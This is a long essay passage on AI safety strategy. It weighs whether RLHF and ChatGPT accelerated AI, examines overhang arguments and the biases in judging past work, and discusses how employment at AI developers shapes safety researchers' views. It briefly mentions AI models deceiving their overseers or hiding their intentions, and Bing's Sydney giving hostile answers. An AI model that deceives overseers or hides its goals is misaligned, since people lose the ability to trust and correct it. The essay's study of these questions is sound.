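| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's post | Everything the AI safety community did | At most 24 to 48 months |

Much of the range comes from counting different things, but the two estimates for ChatGPT still differ by a factor of four to eight. Neither man offered a detailed calculation. Christiano said he hadn't thought about his figure much, and Habryka said he was very uncertain about his multiplier.

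Under the illustrative figure used earlier, each lost month adds 0.005 to the total risk, so losing four days would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, while losing 16 weeks would add nearly two points. If RLHF were responsible for the full 16-week loss, it would have had to make every developer's AI safer by nearly two points to offset that increase.

Critics also argued that small capability gains compound. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano, holds that a slight push early on an exponential curve can bring catastrophe much closer. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind pointed out that the "slight" push in its graph equalled a third to a half of the time remaining. He also objected that compounding doesn't increase the time lost. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery adds 10% to today's level. That progress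 would otherwise have taken about seven weeks, so the field reaches every later milestone about seven weeks early.

The objection is correct if a discovery moves the field ahead once without changing its growth rate. But a discovery can also raise the growth rate. If it raises the rate by 1%, the field reaches a milestone ten years away about five weeks sooner, and one twenty years away about ten weeks sooner. ChatGPT probably raised the growth rate, because it brought money into AI and drew in companies that kept working on it afterwards.

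### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

RLHF is responsible for little of this if ChatGPT would have been just as popular without it. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it before the public realised how good language models had become.

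Christiano pointed to two models that OpenAI sold to software developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly. It had trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with full RLHF. Christiano judged the difference real but modest. Some regular users agreed that the big improvement had come earlier, between the untuned model and text-davinci-002. Another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT clearly better from the first day. The comparison isn't a clean test of full RLHF, because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. It also can't show how a model would do without human ratings, because both models learned from them.

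Habryka's counterexample was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic answers. He thought Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was not commercially viable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot and some earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence because Habryka based his account of its training on a guess by the writer Gwern, which Ngo later repeated as fact.

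To reconcile these observations, one commenter suggested that RLHF may only slightly improve a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones. A user who can pick the best of five answers would hardly notice the difference, while a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot would see it immediately.

OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When Ngo quoted this against Christiano, he added in brackets that OpenAI had trained the larger model with supervised fine-tuning. If so, that would be a serious problem for Christiano, because RLHF would have beaten the alternative he had called nearly as good, using a model with less than 1% of the parameters.

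But the bracketed words appear to be a mistake. OpenAI's own sentence doesn't contain them, and its InstructGPT paper describes the comparison as being with ordinary GPT-3, which hadn't been trained on human examples or rankings. Ngo cited a chart in the paper that compares every model with a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, which probably caused the confusion. InstructGPT had learned from both human examples and rankings, so its win over ordinary GPT-3 shows that the two together were extremely valuable, but not how much of the value came from RLHF.

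Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its raters and then asked raters to judge it, which would exaggerate the improvement. Ngo replied that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still found it suspicious that Christiano had published such a dramatic result and then left it out of his assessment of RLHF. Christiano's post also doesn't mention ChatGPT in its main text, though he discussed it at length with Habryka in the comments.

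Researchers could largely settle how much RLHF improves a chatbot with an experiment. They could train two copies of the same pretrained model at the same cost, one with good supervised training and the other with RLHF, and let people who had supplied none of the training data use both for a few weeks. They would need to record the worst answers as well as the average ones. The experiment would not show whether the public would have ignored a slightly worse chatbot in 2022.

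### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano also thought that other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. He was especially confident about ChatGPT, because Schulman's team built it and Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and liked to make useful things. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety, and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

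Habryka also noted that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

DeepMind's history also supports him. According to Ngo, its leaders had strong scientific views about how to build general AI and paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models. The few people there who thought seriously about general AI mostly believed it would have to learn in a body or a virtual world. Irving changed this when he arrived from OpenAI and urged his colleagues to take language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's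 chief executive, later said he had not expected the method to work, but that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

So when safety researchers at OpenAI reasoned that someone else would do the work anyway, that person was often a former colleague who could have reasoned the same way. If they had all held back, the work might have taken much longer. But by early 2022 Google had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF. One critic of Ngo's post argued that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on anyway, only more slowly and with less focus.

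Amodei has said that in 2022 Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it, for fear of speeding up the race. A commenter who relayed this wanted to hear it from somebody with less of a stake, but Ngo also credits Anthropic with holding back. If the account is true, a company other than OpenAI could have launched something like ChatGPT and chose not to, so Christiano's argument would be right about who had the technology but wrong about what they would do with it. The same commenter suspected that Anthropic lost a great deal of public and political influence by waiting, and a defender of the speed claim would want it to have that influence.

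### What did safety research gain?

Despite the time lost, Christiano thought RLHF had helped safety researchers in several ways. It let them observe failures they had previously only argued about, and it taught them to turn theories into working systems. More ambitious methods also needed the same components. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Training on the judge's verdicts requires much of what RLHF requires.

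Under questioning, he conceded that these benefits had come later than he planned. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. He found this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact.

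Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had no effect if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner is itself an effect, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefit. He was right on both points, but the chance that others would soon have done the work reduces the benefit as well as the harm, as with the engineer whose company could hire someone else.

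Ngo doubts the benefit was large to begin with. He says that the more principled methods RLHF was meant to lead to have essentially never arrived, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI. Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team working on how to supervise very capable AI, defended the original decision. He argued that if researchers skip the simple method and debate then seems to work, they can't tell whether the debate helped or the results came entirely from the human ratings. He also pointed out that today's AI could be worse, since it mostly doesn't cause the havoc it could and does much of its reasoning in text that people can read.

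Marks agreed that he should rethink his career if this kind of work had made things worse, and he asked Ngo to carefully weigh the harm against the good. Ngo declined because he doesn't think anyone can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise, and he attributed the good news mostly to luck. He had also said in the post that he wasn't confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world. His complaint is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. Ngo's history is therefore useful evidence of who did what, but it doesn't show that RLHF raised the total risk.

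After a reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF, Ngo said he moved a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Yudkowsky praised the researchers for predicting that the method would break down if they pushed it too far, and for measuring how far was too far. In a post about why he left for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Irving wrote that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI, and that he thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

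### Did faster progress then make later progress safer?

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have kept underestimating AI, and spending on it would have stayed low for longer. Once they noticed what it could do, spending would have risen sharply and progress would have been more abrupt. He thought this effect cancelled most of the benefit of going slower.

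Suppose that AI becomes advanced enough for researchers to study its real dangers, and that it then takes another 96 units of work to make it capable of taking over. If the field moves quickly, it reaches the first point after eight years and does 8 units of work a month, so the dangerous period that follows lasts 12 months. If the field moves slowly, it reaches that point after ten years with more chips and money, does 16 units a month, and the dangerous period lasts six months. Moving quickly therefore removes 24 months before the dangerous period and adds six months to it. This helps safety only if a month in the dangerous period is worth more to safety research than four earlier months. Christiano could accept that, because he expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous.

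But early success can also attract resources. If the quick field can do 12 units a month by the time it reaches the dangerous stretch, that stretch lasts eight months. The field has then gained only two months for the 24 it lost, and each would have to be worth 12 ordinary months to make up for the loss. At 16 units a month, it has gained no time.

Ngo thinks something like this happened. He also objects that safety-minded people have used the argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI progress, including better algorithms, more investment and getting more out of existing models. Each time, they assumed that something else would hold AI back later. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whatever no safety researcher has yet decided to work on. He remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would help use up spare computing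 power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply.

Chips looked like the best candidate for a lasting bottleneck, because factories take years to build. Ngo thinks this fails too, because several prominent safety researchers now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone. A commenter replied that even a software-driven explosion would be slower with fewer chips to run on, so an earlier explosion would still be more gradual. This is a good answer to Ngo's claim that the argument is no longer coherent. But the same commenter granted that impressive AI might lead companies to build more chips, which could undermine the argument. Another commenter expected the explosion to arrive just as spending on hardware was growing fastest, which would make the timing of the earlier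 acceleration about as bad as possible. Marks, who defended RLHF on other grounds, said the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that using up an overhang can be the same as advancing AI. Players of the text game AI Dungeon and people around them knew that language models do better when they reason step by step a few years before the trick became widely known. Companies then began training their models to reason this way. The overhang argument implies that somebody should have publicised the trick sooner. The post claims that the delay slowed progress drastically, but as the commenter from DeepMind pointed out, it gives little reason to think the effect was so large.

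Spending figures could help to settle the dispute. If ChatGPT only brought forward investment that was coming anyway, investment growth should eventually fall below what people would have expected without ChatGPT. There was no sign of that in 2025. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of that year. Experiments could measure how much AI research slows when researchers have fewer chips, which would show whether hardware can still limit progress. It would also help to compare how much safety researchers learn in a month from the newest models and from older ones, because Christiano's side of the argument depends on a large difference.

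An engineer who defends cheaper training as a way to use up an overhang is repeating the same argument. She should be able to name an input that will still be scarce when AI becomes dangerous, and explain why her company's success won't pay for more of it.

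## Why do people overrate the good their past work did?

Christiano and Habryka agreed on most of what had happened at OpenAI, but their estimates of how much sooner ChatGPT would bring powerful AI differed by a factor of four to eight. Both were making retrospective impact assessments, which are judgements of how much good or harm past work did. To make one, an assessor compares the real world with a counterfactual, the world as it would have been if nobody had done the work. Nobody can observe that world, so the assessor has to imagine it. Someone who hopes their work did good can easily imagine it in their own favour without noticing.

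### Two standards for the same project

Suppose the engineer's team finishes a cheaper way to train models and a better test for dangerous behaviour, both six months ahead of the company's schedule. Looking back, she reasons that rivals would have had the same training method a month later, so she counts one month of harm. She doesn't ask who else was working on the test, so she counts all six months as benefit.

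She has compared the harm with what the whole field would have done, but the benefit with what her company would have done. If other people would also have produced the test within a month, she should count one month of each. If she uses her company's schedule instead, she should count six months of each. The last two columns of the table give the net benefit if a month of harm matters as much as a month of benefit, and if it matters twice as much.

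| What she compares her work with | Months of harm | Months of benefit | Net, equal weights | Net, harm counts double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her company's schedule for both | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| The whole field for both | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The field for harm, her company for benefit | 1 | 6 | +5 | +4 |

Different figures for harm and benefit can be right. Many companies pay for cheaper training and few people design tests for dangerous behaviour, so the field might have taken five months longer to develop the test. But she needs evidence for that. If a single technique does both the harm and the good, as RLHF did, she has to subtract the same number of months from both.

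### Simultaneous discovery

We can estimate how soon others would have made an advance by looking for people who made it independently at about the same time. *Leading The Parade*, a post on LessWrong, compares many famous scientists to a person who marches slightly ahead of everyone else in a parade but has no influence on the route. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so mathematics would have lost little if either of them had done something else.

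Two famous advances made in the late 1940s at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, give very different results on this test. The inventors of the transistor worried that researchers at Purdue University would beat them to it. *Adjacent Possible* quotes Jon Gertner's history of the laboratory, which says that even the inventors had little doubt that someone else in the United States or Europe would soon have succeeded. William Shockley also devised a different transistor a few months after his colleagues John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first. This is weaker evidence than the competition from Purdue, because Shockley worked in the same laboratory and already knew that a transistor was possible.

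Claude Shannon had no such rivals when he developed information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry. The main earlier work, by Nyquist and Hartley, was about twenty years old, and nobody had got much further with it. Shannon didn't depend on new instruments or data either. *Leading The Parade* concludes that the core ideas would probably have taken decades to appear without him.

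This kind of evidence has limits. Commenters on *Leading The Parade* disagreed about whether Alan Turing had been close to Shannon's idea. A commenter on *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* objected that a lone discovery is hard to interpret, because the field may have been ready for it anyway. Once the first discoverer publishes, nobody can find out how long the second would have taken. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are an exception, because scientists ignored them for decades until several others rediscovered them. Mendel therefore seems to have changed little, despite being so far ahead.

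An assessor therefore has to estimate how long the advance would have taken without them. Google had a conversational model before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a popular chatbot was probably at most a few years away. It is less clear how long RLHF would have taken. Some of the other companies that used it early got it from people who had left OpenAI, and former colleagues, like Shockley, don't count as independent discoverers.

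### The best of ten stories

Even an assessor who treats harm and benefit alike has to choose a counterfactual. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or only faster. They might have lost their influence there and moved to a university. Somebody else might have founded a similar company. These scenarios are all plausible, and they lead to different conclusions about whether founding Anthropic lowered the risk.

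Suppose a project's true effect is zero, and an assessor can think of ten equally plausible counterfactuals. Each one gives an estimate that is wrong by some random amount. Assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, σ. The average of the ten estimates will then usually be close to zero. But the largest of them will, on average, be:

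1.54σ

If σ is four weeks of safety progress, the most favourable of the ten stories will show a benefit of about six weeks from a project that achieved nothing. The chance that at least one of the ten shows a benefit is 1,023 in 1,024.

An assessor can get a similar result by imagining stories one at a time, instead of comparing ten, and stopping at the first that shows a benefit. She will need only two on average, and her estimate will average 0.8σ. She could sincerely believe she was careful, since she may well have rejected a story before accepting one.

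The errors probably aren't fully independent, because most of the stories will share assumptions about, say, how fast Google would have moved. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the best of ten overstates the effect by about 1.1σ instead. But averaging the stories won't remove a mistake that all ten share.

People seem to choose comparisons that suit them. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein wrote to school board presidents and heads of teachers' unions across Pennsylvania. They asked each for a list of comparable nearby towns, whose salaries help to show what a fair salary would be. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of their research, reports that this study found a self-serving bias in what the two sides considered fair. Choosing a comparable town is much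 like choosing a counterfactual. But some of the unions and boards may have been bargaining when they answered, so their lists may not reflect what they believed.

### Bargainers who read the same evidence

Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments are better evidence of sincere bias, because participants earned money or credit towards a course grade for being accurate. Pairs of people, randomly assigned to play plaintiff or defendant, argued over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. Both players read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew that the other had them too. Before bargaining, each privately predicted what a judge had awarded based on the same evidence. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Because the players knew their roles before they read the evidence, they could read it with one side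 in mind.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to reduce the bias, using 98 business students. The 49 pairs had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. In 23 of the pairs, both students first read a short warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

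| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The researchers had earlier tried telling people about the bias, which had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. An engineer who has read about motivated reasoning may therefore be no better protected from it than one who hasn't.

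These students became biased within minutes, over a stranger's accident and part of a course grade. Someone judging years of their own work has far more at stake, so their bias could well be larger. But the researchers could check the figure the students were predicting, whereas nobody can check what would have happened without RLHF. The sample was also small, and the standard error of the $4,676 gap is over $6,000, so the list may have left a good deal of bias in place. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

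### Hindsight

People also tend to think that whatever happened was likely to happen. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence saying that one of four possible outcomes had happened, although three of the four were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the description.

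Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. In all 24 such comparisons Fischhoff made across the different events and groups, the reported outcome seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the importance of the British officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. When Fischhoff asked students in a second experiment to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

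FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labour disputes, so the two failures give more reason to doubt the effect's size than its existence.

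Now that hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, it seems obvious that somebody would have built a popular one, but this was much less obvious to DeepMind's leaders when they paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Hindsight can therefore make the harm from an advance look inevitable, so that people attribute less of it to their own work. In principle, it should make the safety benefits look inevitable too. But a researcher who struggled for years with a safety method may remember how uncertain its success was and know nothing of the similar struggles behind a rival's product. Fischhoff's students had no such memories, so we can't learn from his experiments how common this is.

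### More than 100% of the credit

When several people share work, the credit they claim often adds up to more than 100%. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) describes a classic 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly, in which married couples estimated their own responsibility for household activities such as making breakfast and shopping. When the researchers added the two spouses' estimates together, the total was more than 100%.

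Caruso and colleagues put a similar question to 197 people who had written academic papers with three to six authors. They asked some only how much of the work they had done, and asked the rest to think about each co-author's contribution before answering. The table gives the average claims of first, second and third authors, with totals calculated from those averages.

| Position in the list of authors | Asked only about own share | Thought about co-authors first |
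| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| Second | 38.2% | 32.6% |
| Third | 30.0% | 25.3% |
| Total | 127.9% | 114.0% |

The first three authors can't have done more than 100% of the work on any paper, so the claims look too high even in the second group. Some of the excess may be because authors who did more of the work were more likely to reply. Overclaiming seems to be worse in larger groups. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40* reports that claims exceeded 140% in some teams of eight or more people. AI projects often involve far more people than that.

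People overrate the good their past work did partly out of vanity and partly because they remember more of their own work than of other people's, which they often weren't there to see. They also overestimate their share of bad outcomes, which vanity would not explain. How easily examples come to mind also matters. When Caruso and colleagues asked Harvard students to list their contributions to a group project, those who had to list three claimed more of the credit than those who had to list ten, probably because finding ten was hard. A researcher who has to list three achievements for her annual review might overestimate her importance as a result.

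*On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility* reports that people overestimate their share of a task when there are many contributions to remember, but can underestimate it when there are few.

Credit can also add up to more than 100% without anyone making a mistake. If responsible scaling policies needed both METR's idea and Anthropic's willingness to go first, each could truthfully say that the policies would not exist without it, and a donor who added the two claims would count the benefit twice. A commenter on *Leading The Parade* suggested using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that gives each contributor the average of what they would add across every possible order of arrival. With two necessary contributors, whoever arrives second adds the whole benefit, so each gets half. Either way of counting is defensible, but an assessor who claims all of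 a shared benefit can't then accept only a small share of a shared harm.

### Missing harms and missing people

A safety team can list its papers, its tests and the people it trained. If its work also brought dangerous AI four days closer, no record of the work would show that harm, and nobody could point to a victim. At the illustrative rate of 0.005 a month, four days would add about 0.0007 to the probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, the expected loss would be about five million lives.

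A project can produce papers, train researchers and attract users, citations and funding without making AI safer. The benefit of most safety work is a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe, which is as hard to see as any harm the work did. People overrate their past work when they count its visible output as a benefit but demand proof before counting the harm.

The people who could describe the harm may also have left. Suppose 100 researchers join a company to make it safer, and after some years half of them think their work did good and half think it did harm. If 80% of the disappointed ones leave, and 20% of the others, 50 people remain, and 40 of them think the work did good. A survey of the remaining researchers would find 80% approval, although only half of the original group approved. OpenAI has lost many safety researchers in this way, including the group that founded Anthropic.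 A company can strengthen the effect by dismissing or moving people who dissent, as *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes.

### How much AI safety work has anyone evaluated?

Good evaluations could correct some of these errors, but they are rare even for work that is fairly easy to evaluate. At least $70 million has gone into programmes that train people for careers in AI safety. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them checked what 17 such programmes had published about their results.

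| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a group of participants started | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Reservations about the method alongside its main figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned what would have happened without it had relied on participants' own opinions. MATS, which gives trainee researchers a mentor and a stipend, was among the most open. In a survey that 46% of its alumni answered, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The reviewer suspected that people this keen would probably have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS may partly be measuring how well it selects people.

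A programme adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the job. Suppose 100 alumni find jobs, but 50 of them would have done so anyway, and employers could have filled 40 of the other 50 jobs with equally good people. The programme has then added ten people, though it can truthfully advertise 100 placements. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on whether employers would have found someone as good.

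A defender of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, and that a large funder had evaluated it in detail without publishing the results. The defender also doubted that outside evaluators would understand AI safety well enough to evaluate it better. These points are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check an unpublished evaluation. Capabilities work done for safety's sake is even harder to evaluate, because it has no rejected applicants to compare with and its effects spread across the whole industry.

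Karnofsky, who has spent years deciding which AI safety projects to fund, said on a podcast that the odds of his own work helping were "worse than 51/49", by which he meant closer to even. He thought people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the odds of an action doing good move towards 50% as they learn of more considerations. He still thought AI safety was a great field to work in.

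These views are compatible if the stakes are large enough. A 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm gives an expected benefit of 2 units. A safer project with odds of 60 to 40, but only 10 units at stake, has the same expected benefit. But when the odds are so close to even, a small bias can change whether the work seems to help or harm. If someone's uncertainty about their effect follows a normal distribution and they give themselves a 51% chance of helping, their expected benefit is only a fortieth of a standard deviation. Picking the best of ten stories about their effect, if the stories vary about as widely, would add around sixty times that amount to their estimate.

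### Critics choose counterfactuals too

A defender of past work can fairly reply that the same errors could also make an assessment too harsh. The least favourable of ten stories is, on average, 1.54σ below the truth. A critic can also reverse the engineer's double standard by counting six months of harm and only one month of benefit. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic doubted that the AI safety movement had made much difference to interpretability research, because companies would have wanted it anyway to reassure customers who dislike black boxes. Another participant suggested that the movement might have started the race between frontier developers earlier. Both could be right, but someone who accepts both should ask whether companies would also have started racing anyway, since they had commercial reasons to do so.

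Judging people in hindsight can be just as unfair to them. Fischhoff found that the more unlikely an outcome had seemed, the more people raised their estimate of its odds after learning that it had happened. Few people in 2017 expected RLHF to help produce one of the most popular products in history, so critics who know that it did may greatly overestimate what its inventors could have foreseen. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them can become overconfident about the future. This applies both to critics who are sure the next safety technique will backfire and to researchers who are sure it won't.

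People who have left a company are no more representative than those who stayed. In the earlier example, 40 of the 50 who left thought the work had done harm. People also overestimate their share of bad outcomes, so a researcher who regrets her work may exaggerate how much she sped up AI.

These biases are a reason to give less weight to a verdict on a project from anyone who had a stake in the project and chose the comparison after seeing the result. They don't show that RLHF, or any other project, did more harm than good. A verdict is more informative if someone with the opposite view has had a chance to challenge its assumptions. Habryka and Christiano's exchange brought them closer on how much investment ChatGPT had attracted, but not on how many weeks that money had sped up AI development.

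## How does working at a developer affect judgement about it?

Someone who joins a developer to make it safer has to keep judging whether the company deserves the help, while relying on it for pay, colleagues and information. In 2026 Leo Gao wrote on LessWrong that these conditions badly distort how safety researchers at AI companies reason. He knew the conditions from experience. In late 2025, posting as leogao, he had noted that his views were not necessarily those of OpenAI's whole interpretability team. He didn't tell people to avoid such jobs, but wanted them to count the distortion as a drawback. As evidence he listed six tendencies, but he described no incidents that readers could check.

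### How speed comes to look like safety work

Companies reward safety researchers for work that helps the product. In a reply to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Gao wrote that an alignment project at OpenAI gets a huge boost if it improves capabilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in a model the public already uses. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that publishes research and puts promising techniques into the company's products. Suppose a researcher can either make a model follow instructions more faithfully or study how a far more capable model might hide its intentions. Only the work on instructions will improve this year's product. If she is promoted for several such projects, she may come to see improving the product as safety work, even when the improvement is a colleague's cheaper training method.

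Gao also thought that company researchers had little incentive to ask how a method that works now might fail later, and that they strongly preferred visible results to abstract arguments. Both tendencies make lost time seem less important. A researcher whose method keeps working has little reason to think six more months would matter. The main reasons for wanting more time, such as the worry that a cleverer model will deceive its overseers, concern systems nobody has built yet. Gao thought LessWrong's users should trust direct evidence slightly more, so his complaint was that company researchers take this trust too far.

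Another item on his list was the belief that it is good to make the company go faster and win, which he thought was especially common at Anthropic. People who hold this belief assume the speed claim from the start. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think theirs would use power better than whichever company replaced it. They can't all be right. If three companies differ in how careful they are, and whatever influence one loses goes equally to the other two, then the staff of the least careful company are wrong to believe this, though they may be as sincere as everyone else. The commenter still thought the reasoning sensible for people who know that their company will use its power well.

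Staff also tend to explain their impact in terms of tiny changes to very large projects. A change to a chatbot that prevents one harmful answer in a million does twice as much good if the chatbot has twice as many users. If a researcher measures her impact this way, it rises whenever her employer grows, even if her work gets no better. She may also pass over a more ambitious project that could help every developer.

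Finally, Gao thought staff overestimate the value of what they know and underestimate outside work. If useful safety research requires access to the newest models, only the leading company can do it, and keeping that company ahead seems necessary for safety.

### Ellsberg's warning about secrets

A reader answered Gao with a warning about secret clearances that Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, once gave Henry Kissinger. Ellsberg said that people who gain access to the most secret intelligence soon forget they ever lacked it and think everyone without it is a fool. They take two or three years to notice how often the secrets are incomplete or wrong. Meanwhile, they become almost unable to learn from outsiders, because they keep wondering whether an outsider would give the same advice if he knew what they know. Eventually they stop listening and think only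 about what they want the outsider to believe.

In a later conversation, Ellsberg urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions about Vietnam up to 1968. Kissinger doubted he had anything to learn from them, because his government made policy very differently.

One reply, apparently Gao's, said the warning matched his experience exactly, and that most staff had worked at a developer for less than two or three years. Gao has also written that OpenAI roughly doubled in size every year he was there. If nobody had left, half the staff would have been there less than a year and seven-eighths less than three. Most would not yet have had as long as Ellsberg thought people need to learn the limits of secret information.

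The comparison is only one man's account of government officials, and AI companies' secrets don't last as long. Staff find out within weeks of a model's release whether they overrated it. But their early knowledge is mostly about models. An engineer who gets to use a model two months before its release knows more about its abilities than the public does, but she may know little more than an outsider about whether her managers would give up a lead under pressure, and the speed claim depends on whether they would.

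Inside knowledge can even mislead a developer's staff about its models. Staff sometimes call a new release their best-aligned model yet. One of Gao's readers suggested that they may be comparing it with unreleased versions that behaved much worse, which makes an ordinary, flawed model look good.

### Causes that need no bad faith

A company can end up with overconfident staff even if everyone is honest. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical project with a 10% chance of destroying the world, and a company that hires people who think the risk is low enough to accept. If qualified people's estimates are normally distributed around the true 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and only those with estimates below 10% take the job, the staff will put the risk at about 7% on average. When they compare estimates, they will find that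 sensible colleagues agree with them.

Gao called selective hiring "very real" at OpenAI. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, he wrote, and many who care a lot leave because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk seriously. Anthropic probably selects instead for people who trust it more than its rivals, since they can join even if AI terrifies them. Selecting for that trust matters more for the speed claim, which depends on the difference in risk between developers and hardly at all on the overall level.

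Shares give staff another reason to want their company to win. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), an advertisement for a safety research job, offered $250,000 to $445,000 a year plus equity. If a researcher owns shares worth $1 million and a delay cuts the company's value by 5%, she loses $50,000, while the benefit of the delay is spread across everyone on Earth. This can affect her judgement even if she isn't greedy, by making the case for delay seem a little less convincing. Pledging the shares to charity doesn't remove the problem, since she then has an altruistic reason to want a high share price.

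Money may matter less to senior staff. Gao thought quite a few of them no longer worked for money, and wanted to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future. But those ambitions also make it attractive to work at the company that makes the major advances first.

Friendship can have a similar effect. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at a frontier developer or in the same office. Someone who decides that her company is making the world more dangerous is also judging her friends' work. Most of the people Transformer spoke to thought that researchers handled these ties in good faith, but a researcher acting in good faith would still find that judgement unpleasant.

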